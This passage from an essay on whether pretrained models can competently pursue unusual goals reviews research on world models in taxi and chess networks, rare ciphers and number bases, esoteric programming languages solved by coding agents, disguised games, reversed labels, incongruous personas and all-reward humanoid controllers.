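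Suppose nobody in the data has the aim of the ten-choice task, but eight of the ten choices are the same as in some familiar task. If the model gets each of those eight right 95% of the time and guesses the other two, its chance of success is 0.95⁸ × 0.5², or about 17%, compared with 0.1% for guessing all ten. If it can also work out the last two by reasoning, as it could with a little arithmetic on primes, it may get close to the expert's 60%.

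Borrowed habits can also do harm. If a familiar habit causes the model to get each of the last two choices right only 5% of the time, its chance of success falls to 0.95⁸ × 0.05², or about 0.2%. Guessing at those two steps would have been much better. The habit of guarding one's pieces probably does this kind of harm in losing chess.

So the outcome depends on how many steps the unfamiliar goal shares with familiar ones, and on whether the AI can tell which habits to drop. A general model of the world, separate from anyone's goals, would help with both. Several groups have looked for such a model in small networks trained on a single activity whose rules the researchers know.

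### Taxi routes with and without a purpose

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as north or south-east. Each network learned to predict the next turn without ever seeing a map of the 4,580 intersections.

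The first training set used the shortest route for each taxi ride. The second added noise to the street lengths, as traffic might, and then used the shortest route. In the third, the taxi wandered at random. The networks trained on each set all produced legal routes for at least 96% of new pairs of start and destination, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

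Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn and let the network continue from there. A legal route to the destination always remained.

| Share of routes that were valid | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on noisy shortest routes | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
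| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The networks trained on purposeful driving failed badly when something pushed them off the efficient path. The one trained on aimless driving performed almost as well as before until most of its turns were being overruled. People's records resemble the purposeful routes in that people mostly go where their aims take them, and a strange aim would often lead to places they rarely go.

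The comparison is imperfect because the networks also differed in size and amount of training data. The random walks supplied 4.7 billion tokens, the noisy routes 1.7 billion and the shortest routes 120 million, and the shortest-route network was much smaller than the other two. But the amount of data can't easily explain the whole pattern, because the noisy-route network had 14 times as much data and about 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-route network, yet handled detours no better. The variety of places and turns in the random walks probably mattered as well.

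Even the random-walk network did poorly on a stricter test. Two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, should allow the same continuations. Vafa and colleagues found that the network met this standard in only half of cases. The street map they reconstructed from its routes contained impossible streets and flyovers, and they concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the real map.

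Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the same random-walk network and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found an internal direction for each intersection, and could read the exact set of legal turns from 99.4% of these directions. They also tested whether the network represented the streets between intersections, by inserting one intersection's direction into its internal state and feeding it a turn. For 76.6% of streets, the direction for the correct next intersection then strengthened the most.

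Beckmann and colleagues also found a "goal compass", a separate internal signal for the direction of the destination. When they changed the signal to point in a new direction, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations. This is close to the division the hopeful view needs, between a map that works for any destination and a smaller part that chooses among legal moves.

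They blame the odd routes on the network losing track of the taxi's position. The directions for thousands of intersections overlap in a small internal space, and when the signal for the current position weakens, the signal for a wrong intersection can dominate. This happens most when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of states in ordinary rides meet those conditions, compared with 5.4% in the test that produced the strange map. Strengthening the position signal removed much of the error. A network can therefore have a good map and still fail in situations that were rare in its training.

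This is only partly encouraging for strange goals. The network with the map learned from random walks, the least purposeful of the three training sets, and its compass points only to places. The same map could serve a passenger who wanted as many left turns as possible, but the network would need a new part to steer toward that goal, and nothing in its training would have produced one.

### Chess players under attack

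The taxi results suggest that random behaviour teaches the rules of a world better than purposeful behaviour. Vafa and colleagues found the same with the board game Othello. When 10% of moves were random detours, a network trained on synthetic games still played legally in 97% of games, while one trained on championship games did so in 5%. But Karvonen notes that there were only 132,921 championship games, compared with 16 million synthetic ones, and he suspected that the size of the championship collection was the problem.

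In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models on random, human and engine games, using several training methods, and then tested them against adversaries. The adversary plays White, makes only legal moves, and wins if the model replies with an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over. The best adversary uses the model's own probabilities to pick the move that makes an illegal reply most likely.

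With ordinary next-token training, this adversary beat the model trained on 10 million random games 97% of the time, and the model trained on 16 million human games only about 39% of the time. Purposeful play appears to have taught the rules better. But about half of the successes against the random-game model were false declarations that the game had ended, so the difference in illegal moves may be smaller than the difference in success rates.

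Both tests began with openings from each model's own training data. When Balogh and Jelasity instead gave the human-game model random openings, the adversary's success rate rose to 67% after 20 random moves, about 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. They think the model had seemed reliable because it kept returning games to familiar positions. It can do this in chess because it makes half the moves. In the taxi test, the detours overrode the network's choices, which may be why purposeful training looked so much worse there.

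Balogh and Jelasity also point out that a model trained on good games, and shown only the move someone played, has no direct way to distinguish illegal moves from bad ones, because strong players make neither. This hardly matters for an ordinary aim, but it could matter a great deal for a strange one, since the agent may need exactly the moves that are bad for everyone else. Similarly, a shop manager who had learned only from successful shops might treat a loss-making price as impossible.

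They trained some models to give equal probability to every legal move instead of predicting the move played. The moves these models rated as plausible matched the legal moves more closely. Adversaries still made most of them fail eventually, and many of those trained on large collections of games failed suddenly once a game ran longer than any in their training data.

It is also unclear how much chess models use the board positions that researchers find inside them. When Karvonen deleted a piece from his model's internal board, the share of its moves that were legal on the altered board rose from about 41% to 92%, which is good evidence that the model was using the board. Balogh and Jelasity, however, found that the board positions they read from their models had little to do with the next move. They read only the last layer, while Karvonen made his changes mostly in the middle layers, so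 their models may have finished using the board before the last layer.

Language models learn from much more than records of play. Their training data also includes rule books, accounts of failure, and arguments about moves nobody should make, which could teach them what is possible as distinct from what is wise. Vafa and colleagues offer a little evidence on language models, and it is mixed. In puzzles about seating three people, GPT-4 solved every case that had a single answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it treated them consistently only 21% of the time, even though its training data certainly included plenty about seating and logic. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may well do better.

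## Tests with unfamiliar means and familiar aims

Researchers have seldom asked models to pursue strange goals, but they have often asked them to do ordinary things in unusual ways, such as reading a message in a rarely used cipher or sorting numbers in a deliberately awkward programming language. Because the aims in these tests are typical of humans, the results can't settle whether competence depends on the goal. The tests do measure how far a model relies on familiar means and notation, which a model with an alien aim might often have to do without.

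### Rare ciphers and odd number bases

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu". Undoing a shift of 2 takes the same procedure as undoing a shift of 3. But people use some of the 25 possible shifts far more than others. A shift of 1 is the natural choice for explaining the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

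McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-4 on all 25 shifts. For each shift, they told it which one they had used, showed it an example, and asked it to decode 100 sentences. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, at least half with a shift of 13, and less than 3% with every other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2. One sentence, shifted by 12 places, should have come out as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The answer has the right number of words and is good English, which is roughly what one would expect from a predictor of plausible text that has failed to decode the sentence.

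McCoy and colleagues compared seven pairs of tasks like this, one common and one rare, and GPT-4 did better on the common task in every pair. It could join the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but the second letters only 3% of the time. In a large collection of web text, the researchers counted 95,942 mentions of alphabetical order and 629 of reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time from A to Z and 32% from Z to A. Reversal alone can't explain this gap, because GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order, which writers mention about equally often.

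In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed a usual assumption in each of 11 tasks. In one task they asked for sums in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and the second column counts nines. In base 9, 45 + 38 is 84 rather than 83, because 5 and 8 make one nine with four left over. On two-digit sums, accuracy sometimes fell from near-perfect in base 10 to near-zero in another base. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10.

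A model might fail such a test because it ignored the altered assumption, so Wu and colleagues added simple comprehension checks, such as asking which number follows a given one in base 9, where 20 follows 18. GPT-4 usually passed the checks but still did worse on the altered tasks. Anyone testing a model on prime takings would want a similar check to distinguish a model that can't pursue the goal from one that hasn't understood it.

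The models usually beat chance on the altered tasks, and a model that was good at the ordinary version of a task tended to be good at the altered one too, so the drop in scores doesn't mean they had only memorised answers. Wu and colleagues also concede that they couldn't always keep the difficulty equal. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and a musician who recalls a tune in its usual key and then transposes it has an extra step. Showing the models sixteen worked examples narrowed the gap in arithmetic, but it stayed large in bases 9, 11 and 16.

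Later models have closed much of the gap on the easier items. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) retested five of the task types on o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It scored about the same on the common and rare versions, with 100% for first-letter acronyms and 99.9% for second-letter ones. The gap returned on harder versions of the tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted better from A to Z than from Z to A, and when the hidden sentence was improbable, it decoded a shift of 13 letters better than a shift of 12. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the rare cipher and the rare acronyms, even though its accuracy was nearly the same as on the common versions.

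Models also do better when the prompt spells out the method. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that strong models improved significantly at shift ciphers when the prompt led them through the message one letter at a time. According to *Strategy-Induct* (2026), prompts that set out a strategy help most with uncommon shifts, possibly because they explain what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet.

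Small models still struggle when a premise contradicts what they have learned. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with counterfactual rules. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the one with 3 billion. The models tended to use memorised facts instead of the stated rules. This looks at least partly like a failure of inclination rather than ability, since a model that reasons from the wrong premise may still be able to reason from the right one.

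### Five obscure programming languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) tested models with much stranger means. They gave five leading models 80 short programming problems, ranging from adding two integers to classical algorithms, and asked for solutions in five languages that almost nobody uses for work. Brainfuck is one of the eight-command languages described earlier. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer reads in several directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play, and Unlambda builds everything from a few abstract functions. A solution counted as correct only if it passed all six of the problem's tests.

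The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. In the obscure languages, no model solved more than 9 of the 80 (11%), or any problem outside the easiest quarter. The prompts included the documentation for each language. Adding three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4 achieved the best result, 9 problems in Befunge-98, when it could see what its program had done and revise it up to five times.

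The errors suggest that the models usually understood what to compute. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of GPT-5.4's programs passed the syntax check. Sharma and Chopra found that the model typically recognised the right sort of algorithm but made mistakes in translating it into code, such as moving one memory cell too far. In the other three languages, between 70% and 100% of its attempts failed before they could run.

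Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse largely to scarce training data. They counted 684,596 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, against 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare. Scarcity must matter, but it doesn't fully explain the scores. The models did best in Befunge-98, which has only 86 projects, and solved nothing in Whitespace, which has 125. Sharma and Chopra also note that these languages are hard by design. Adding two numbers is easier in Python than in Brainfuck for people as well as models, so the drop in scores doesn't measure competence skew alone.

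### When agents can run their code

Three months later, a follow-up paper, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), tested models under much more favorable conditions. It used the same 80 problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. This time the models were agents, connected to software that let them edit files and run commands. An agent could run its code without limit, keep useful files from one problem to the next, and submit up to three answers per problem. After each submission, it received only the number of hidden tests it had passed.

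GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% across the four languages, while Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged 11.3%. Both models had also taken the earlier test, so their scores on the two tests can be compared.

| Problems solved out of 80 | GPT-5.4, best earlier result | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5, best earlier result | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 5 | 79 | 0 | 4 |
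| Befunge-98 | 9 | 80 | 2 | 5 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 80 | 0 | 25 |
| Shakespeare | 2 | 80 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-5.4's earlier scores were far below the limit of its ability. Whitespace went from the hardest language to one of the easiest, so the model's earlier score of zero in that language can't have meant that the problems were too hard for it.

The other four agents fell in between, with averages of 24.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 32.5% for GPT-5.4 mini, 66.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. This spread would have been hard to predict from mainstream tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, which measures how well a model fixes real problems in popular Python projects, the developers report 78.2% for GPT-5.4 and 76.8% for Kimi K2.5. Two models can score nearly the same on familiar work and very differently when the means are unfamiliar, which is another reason not to treat the tasks people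 usually test as a fair sample of all tasks.

### Python programs that write Brainfuck

On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the best agents mostly avoided writing code in these obscure languages directly. They wrote Python programs that generated the code, a technique called metaprogramming.

A small example shows why this helps. Suppose a Brainfuck program has to add the number in cell 5 to the number in cell 2. Starting from cell 5, the code is

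`[-<<<+>>>]`

The brackets mean "repeat until this cell is zero". Each time, the program subtracts one from cell 5, moves three cells left, adds one to cell 2, and moves three cells back. A real solution may need hundreds of such fragments. If the programmer later moves the total to cell 1, every fragment that refers to it needs a different number of arrows, and a single mistake makes everything after it act on the wrong cells. In Python, the programmer can write one function that generates the fragment for adding any cell to any other, with the correct number of arrows, and call it with named cells such as "total". If the layout changes, the programmer can run the Python program again to regenerate all the fragments.

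Sharma and colleagues describe how Opus 4.6 switched to this method. It first wrote a 1,884-character program directly in Brainfuck, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced a 24,500-character program that passed all six. Nothing in the prompt suggested generators, but hobbyists have long written programs that generate Brainfuck, so the idea may well have been in the training data.

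To test how much the method mattered, Sharma and colleagues made the two strongest agents write the obscure languages directly. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 dropped from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Both also dropped sharply in Befunge-98. The agents needed a familiar general-purpose language for the generator, but it didn't have to be Python. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems using JavaScript and 79 using Rust, while Opus 4.6 solved 63 using JavaScript and 55 using Rust.

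Across the two studies, GPT-5.4 solved 5 Brainfuck problems when it could revise its program a few times, 29 when it could run and debug code freely but had to write Brainfuck by hand, and 79 when it could also use a familiar language. The conditions also differed in other ways, since the agents had a lasting workspace and different software around them. Still, trial and error alone left GPT-5.4 well short of what it could do with a familiar language.

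### Advice and working code

Weaker agents might have failed only because they lacked the idea of using a generator. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving three of the agents written advice to use a generator, build reusable parts, and test everything before submitting. The advice was based mainly on what Opus 4.6 had done. In a second version of the test, they added a small library of working Python code that could assign memory cells, do arithmetic and print numbers, but contained no solutions to the problems.

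| Problems solved out of 80 | No help | Written advice | Advice and code library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice made almost no difference, but the library brought Sonnet 4.6 level with Opus 4.6 in Brainfuck. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini could use the library's parts but were poor at building them. Haiku 4.5 could do little even with the parts.

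This failure differs from the suppressed skill in Karvonen's chess model, because telling Sonnet 4.6 what an expert would do didn't bring out any hidden skill at Brainfuck. If a model did badly at an alien aim, a tester could try the same two kinds of help. Improvement from advice alone would suggest that the model had the skill but wasn't using it, while improvement only from working tools would suggest that it couldn't build what the aim required.

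Letting agents run their code more often also helped the weaker ones less. When Sharma and colleagues varied the limit on runs per problem, from three to no limit, Opus 4.6 improved with more runs in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, Sonnet 4.6 improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom. Opus 4.6 also solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet 4.6, since each new problem took fewer tokens once it had a good generator.

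The languages may not have been new to the models. Sharma and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data of the strongest agents, and they claim only that public code is much scarcer in these languages than in mainstream ones.

### Tic-tac-toe in disguise

Rada and Lisý devised disguised tic-tac-toe games that come closer to changing only the notation. They had nine models play 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent, and measured how often a model chose one of the best available moves, ignoring positions where every move was equally good. The table gives the results for six models on ordinary tic-tac-toe and the two hardest disguises.

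| Share of moves that were optimal | Tic-tac-toe | Three numbers that sum to 30 | Crossing a river in three jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 93.7% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 94.9% | 98.6% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 70.3% |

The strongest models played as well as before, or only slightly worse. Some smaller ones played much worse with one disguise but better than usual with the other, and neither disguise made them all play worse. Rada and Lisý also disguised Nim, a game of taking stones from piles, and found that most models again played nearly as well as before.

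Good play in the disguised games is weaker evidence of flexibility than it looks, because the models often recognised the original game. A model that does so can translate the position and play from memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro named tic-tac-toe in 83% of the summaries of its reasoning about the sum-to-30 game, and in 98% of those about the river game. These figures are minimums, since a model may recognise a game without naming it.

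The best evidence against pure recall comes from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It named tic-tac-toe in only 26% of its summaries for the sum-to-30 game, yet 99.1% of its moves were optimal. Rada and Lisý take this to mean that the model was working out its moves. That seems plausible, but tic-tac-toe is a tiny game, and a player can do well by checking whether either side can win on the next move. A model that can work out good moves with nine numbers may be unable to do so in a deeper game.

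Familiarity doesn't guarantee good play either. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each lost all ten games of ordinary Connect Four they played against a search program of moderate strength, making about ten moves per game on average. If a tester had tried only a strange version of Connect Four, the losses might have looked like a weakness at strange games. A test of an alien aim therefore needs a control task that has a familiar aim and requires as much looking ahead.

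### What an ordinary aim leaves open

The goal in each of these tests was something people ordinarily want, such as a readable message, a correct sum, a working program or a win. The results therefore can't distinguish fully general competence from the rival claim described earlier, that pretrained models are good only at goals humans would plausibly have. GPT-5.4's 99.7% and Kimi K2.5's 11.3% each fit both views equally well.

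A few items come close to changing the aim. In the card game SET, a player looks for three cards on which each feature, such as colour, is either all the same or all different. Wu and colleagues reversed the rule for one feature, so that the three cards had to be neither all alike nor all different on it, and the models did worse. The reversal changes which cards count as a success, though the player still wants to complete a set under agreed rules. It also makes any memorised method for finding a set unreliable, so the test can't show whether the lower scores come from the rarer target or the unreliable method.

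GPT-5.4 wrote poor Brainfuck by hand but still solved nearly every problem in it, by doing most of the work in a language it knew well and keeping the unfamiliar part small enough to test. The agents' results count against the cruder view that a model has only a stock of ready responses and fails wherever it has no ready response.

A model could use the same method on some unusual aims. To make a shop's takings a prime number, it could run the shop in the normal way and write a short program to choose the day's last price. To get a high score from a neural network that rates the shop's accounts, it could write a program that runs thousands of made-up accounts through the network and keeps the ones that score well, then look for a way to run the shop that would produce them. The model would not need to have read about anyone with either aim.

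This method needs quick, low-risk and exact feedback, though. A Brainfuck program runs in moments and either gives the right output or doesn't. Trying out prices on real customers takes days and may drive them away, and for some aims nobody can tell how well a plan has worked until years later. The agents also knew exactly what they had to do, unlike players of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to infer. And the method worked only for the stronger agents, so even if one model copes well with unfamiliar means, a less capable model from the same family may not.

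Even when the scores are equal, a model can use many more tokens on the unfamiliar version. GPT-5.4 played ordinary tic-tac-toe and the river version equally well, but used about 807 tokens per move in the first and 3,588 in the second. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number rose from 876 to 2,172. If strange aims also take more tokens, the same model might show no competence skew under a high token limit and a large skew under a low one. A tester comparing profit with prime takings should therefore set the same token limit for both and repeat the comparison at several limits.

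## Tests that change the aim itself

Few experiments give a pretrained model an unusual aim while keeping the rest of its task the same. Most of the closest examples come from research on other questions, such as how a model learns from examples in its prompt or whether a simulated body can move naturally. The results are still relevant to unusual aims, and the most useful ones come from work outside language models.

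### Playing to lose

One way to change an aim is to reverse it. In misère play, the player who makes the last move loses instead of winning. The Nim games that Rada and Lisý disguised were all misère games, in which players took stones from piles of one, three, five and seven, and whoever took the last stone lost.

Reversing the aim of Nim, so that whoever takes the last stone loses, changes very little about how to play it. A player can judge a position in either version by writing the pile sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. Piles of one, three, five and seven, for example, become 001, 011, 101 and 111, which gives counts of two, two and four. When every count is even and some pile has more than one stone, the player about to move will lose against perfect play in both versions. The good moves differ only near the end. With piles of one and three, a player who wants the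 last stone takes two from the larger pile to leave one and one, while a player who wants to avoid it takes all three to leave a single stone.

In one of the disguised versions, players add stones until the piles reach fixed sizes, and whoever completes the last pile loses. The models weren't tested on ordinary Nim, so we can't tell from their scores how much reversing the aim affected them. Avoiding the last stone is also a known aim, and the same piles and rule appear in the 1961 film *Last Year at Marienbad*.

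The problem is different in many other games, where reversing the aim makes good play harder to work out. Suppose a game consists of two mirror-image halves. In normal play, where whoever moves last wins, the second player can always win by answering each move with its mirror image in the other half. *An Investigation of Partizan Misere Games* (2010) points out that following this strategy to the end of a misère game, where whoever moves last loses, guarantees a loss. According to *Restricted developments in partizan misère game theory* (2016), misère strategies are in general neither the same as normal-play strategies nor the reverse of them. Misère play is so unintuitive that almost all research on such games has kept to the normal rule. Losing on purpose can therefore be both rarer in the written record and harder to work out, and a tester couldn't tell from a model's poor score which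 of the two was responsible.

### Reversed labels

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, came closer to a fair comparison. They used prompts that show a model labelled examples and then ask it to label a new one. For instance, a prompt might list film reviews, each marked "positive" or "negative", and end with an unmarked review. They swapped the labels on a growing share of the examples but still scored the model's answers against the true labels. If every label was swapped, a model that ignored the examples would keep its usual score, and one that followed them perfectly would score zero.

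Large models became less accurate as Wei and colleagues swapped more labels, while small models' accuracy often didn't change. The small models apparently kept to the words' normal meanings. There were exceptions, such as a dataset called SUBJ, on which models of every size followed the swapped labels. Wei and colleagues couldn't explain why.

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports the same pattern in both base and chat models, with sixteen examples per prompt. It describes the result less favorably, as a sign that noisy examples can easily mislead a model. But in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), models from the LLaMa and Falcon families usually did significantly worse with swapped labels than with normal ones, even with the largest number of examples tested.

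Naming the feeling in a review and naming the opposite feeling are well-matched objectives, because their descriptions are about equally long and the second needs only one more step. The lower scores with swapped labels therefore look like a real competence skew, though on a minor subject. One could object that only the notation changed, because the model is still sorting reviews, with "negative" now meaning good. The prompts also left the model to infer the reversal. A current model would presumably find the task easy if plainly told to give the opposite label.

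### Characters with unlikely opinions

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, gave models personas, or short descriptions of a character to speak as, and measured steerability, or how reliably each model's text kept to its persona. On average, the models were 9.7% less steerable towards incongruous personas, whose traits rarely go together, than towards congruous ones. The effect was strongest for political personas, where it appeared in every model. GPT-3.5-Turbo did better with incongruous personas based on race or gender.

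A later paper, *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026), describes an incongruous persona, an activist who supports strong climate policy but opposes phasing out coal because she puts a stable electricity grid first. Most people with her background would support the phase-out, so a model that predicts her answer from her background will get it wrong.

She is an author with little weight in the mixture described earlier. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models overgeneralise from the demographic part of the description. That would be a fault in the models' inclinations, and speaking for the activist takes much less skill than keeping a coal plant open. But a model that drifts towards the typical view in a few sentences might drift further over a long task, such as running a shop for the sake of prime takings.

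### One controller for every reward

Tests on simulated bodies come much closer to controlled experiments. A researcher can reward a simulated humanoid for any function of its position and speed, sensible or not, and train a specialist from scratch for each function. The specialist's score then serves as the "best known score" in the competence formula.

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, described how to train a single controller that can pursue whatever reward it receives later. The controller explores its world without any reward and learns where each way of behaving leads. For a way of behaving π, the thing to learn is the successor measure

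M^π(s, a, s′) = Σ_t γ^t · Pr(the body is in position s′ at step t)

where the body starts in position s, takes action a, and then follows π. The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less.

For example, a body might have only three positions and start on the floor, with γ set to one half. One behaviour is to crouch, stand up and stay standing, and the other is to lie still.

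| Discounted time spent | On the floor | Crouching | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get up and stay up | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lie still | 2 | 0 | 0 |

To find the value of a behaviour under some reward, the controller multiplies the time spent in each position by the reward for that position and adds the results. If standing earns 1 point and nothing else counts, getting up is worth 0.5 and lying still is worth 0. If crouching earns 3 points and standing loses 1, getting up is worth 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 1, and lying still is worth 0. The controller can use the same table for both rewards, even though hardly anyone would want the second.

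A realistic body has far too many positions and behaviours for a table. Touati and Ollivier therefore give each behaviour a label z, a list of d numbers, and train two networks that each output a list of d numbers. The forward network F(s, a, z) summarises where the body will go from its present position. The backward network B(s′) summarises how the body can reach s′. Training adjusts the two networks until multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding the products, written F · B, gives approximately the successor measure divided by how common s′ is in the training data.

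When a reward r arrives, the controller averages r(s′) × B(s′) over positions it has visited. The result is a label, z_r. The value of each action is then approximately

value of action a in position s = F(s, a, z_r) · z_r

and the controller takes the action with the highest value.

This works because Touati and Ollivier define behaviour z as always taking the action that maximises F(s, a, z) · z. When z is z_r, that expression is the behaviour's own value under reward r. So the behaviour takes the best action at every step by its own value function, and a behaviour with that property is optimal. The controller amortises optimisation for all rewards at once, so it does no search or further learning.

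Touati and Ollivier prove that the controller is optimal for every bounded reward if training is perfect. If the average error in F · B is at most ε, the loss is at most 3ε × (largest reward) / (1 − γ). With an error of 0.01, a largest reward of 1 and a γ of 0.9, the loss is at most 0.3 out of a possible total reward of 10.

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that perfect training requires d to be at least the number of combinations of position and action. That number is infinite for a body that moves smoothly, so perfect training is impossible for any realistic body. With a smaller d, the predicted values for some rewards are always wrong by an arbitrarily large amount, and larger networks don't remove the problem. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that the controller treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. If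 B recorded only the height of the head, and people raised their hands equally often at every head height, the controller couldn't distinguish a reward for a raised hand from no reward.

So a method designed to work for every reward will still work better for some than for others. Unstable training causes part of the shortfall, since a simpler version by Zheng and colleagues performed 24% better on average across ten test domains. The rest depends on which features of the world B keeps.

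### Adding recordings of people

Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues tried the method on a simulated humanoid with 23 powered body parts (*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2025). Without human data, the controller earned only about 10% of the specialists' reward. It learned roughly how to stand up but not how to stay standing. A body like this can move in so many ways that random exploration seldom finds anything useful.

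They then added 8,902 recordings of people walking, dancing, exercising and doing housework, about 29 hours in all. A third network, the discriminator, learned to distinguish recorded positions from positions the controller produced. The controller now had two things to maximise:

F(s, a, z) · z + α × (expected future success at passing for a recording)

The first term comes from Touati and Ollivier, and α sets the weight given to resembling people. During training, the labels z came from a mix of the recordings, positions the body had reached, and a random draw over all possible labels. Using only labels from the recordings made the controller worse at pursuing rewards.

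Tirinzoni and colleagues tested the finished controller on 45 rewards it had never received in training. For each reward, they also trained a specialist from scratch with no human data, and they ran a planner that used the exact simulator to try out possible movements before each step. On average, the controller earned 61% of the specialists' reward and the planner earned 72%.

| Share of the specialist's reward | Number of rewards | Controller trained with human motion | Planner |
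|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 2 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Moving about upright | 8 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Positions on the ground | 6 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Moving with the body held low | 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Raising the arms | 9 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Crawling | 8 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Spinning | 6 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Jumping | 1 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Handstand | 1 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

In the middle column, everyday movements score near the top and the handstand scores lowest. This pattern looks like a competence skew, but the low handstand score may only mean that handstands are hard, because the planner, which learned nothing from people, did even worse at them.

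Spinning is better evidence, because it was fairly easy for the planner but not for the human-trained controller. The controller earned 80% and 73% of the specialist's reward on two tasks that involve spinning about one axis of the body, but only 3% and 1% on two that involve a different axis. The planner earned at least 73% on all four. Arm-raising shows the opposite pattern, as one would expect if the recordings contain many raised arms and very few of the more acrobatic spins. Confirming this would require counting how often each movement occurs in the recordings. The planner is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because it plans only about a second ahead and so does badly at anything that needs longer preparation.

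The specialists' scores aren't a perfect benchmark either. On one crawling task, the general controller earned 1.32 times the specialist's reward, so the score treated as the best known was too low.

### Reward against natural movement

Some of the missing reward reflects the controller's inclination rather than its ability, because Tirinzoni and colleagues deliberately trained it to move like a person. They showed 50 people videos of the controller and the specialists performing the same tasks. On the reward tasks, viewers thought the controller and the specialists succeeded about equally often. They judged the controller more human-like in 83% of cases and the specialist in 4%. Much of the specialists' extra reward evidently came from movements that earned points without looking more successful to viewers.

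One reward required only that the body's horizontal speed be above a threshold, in any direction and posture. The controller ran forwards, as most people in the recordings do. A specialist given such a vague reward tends to find an unnatural way to earn it. The controller's bias helps when the reward is a clumsy statement of what a person wants, because it fills in what they left out, but it is a handicap when someone wants the odd movement.

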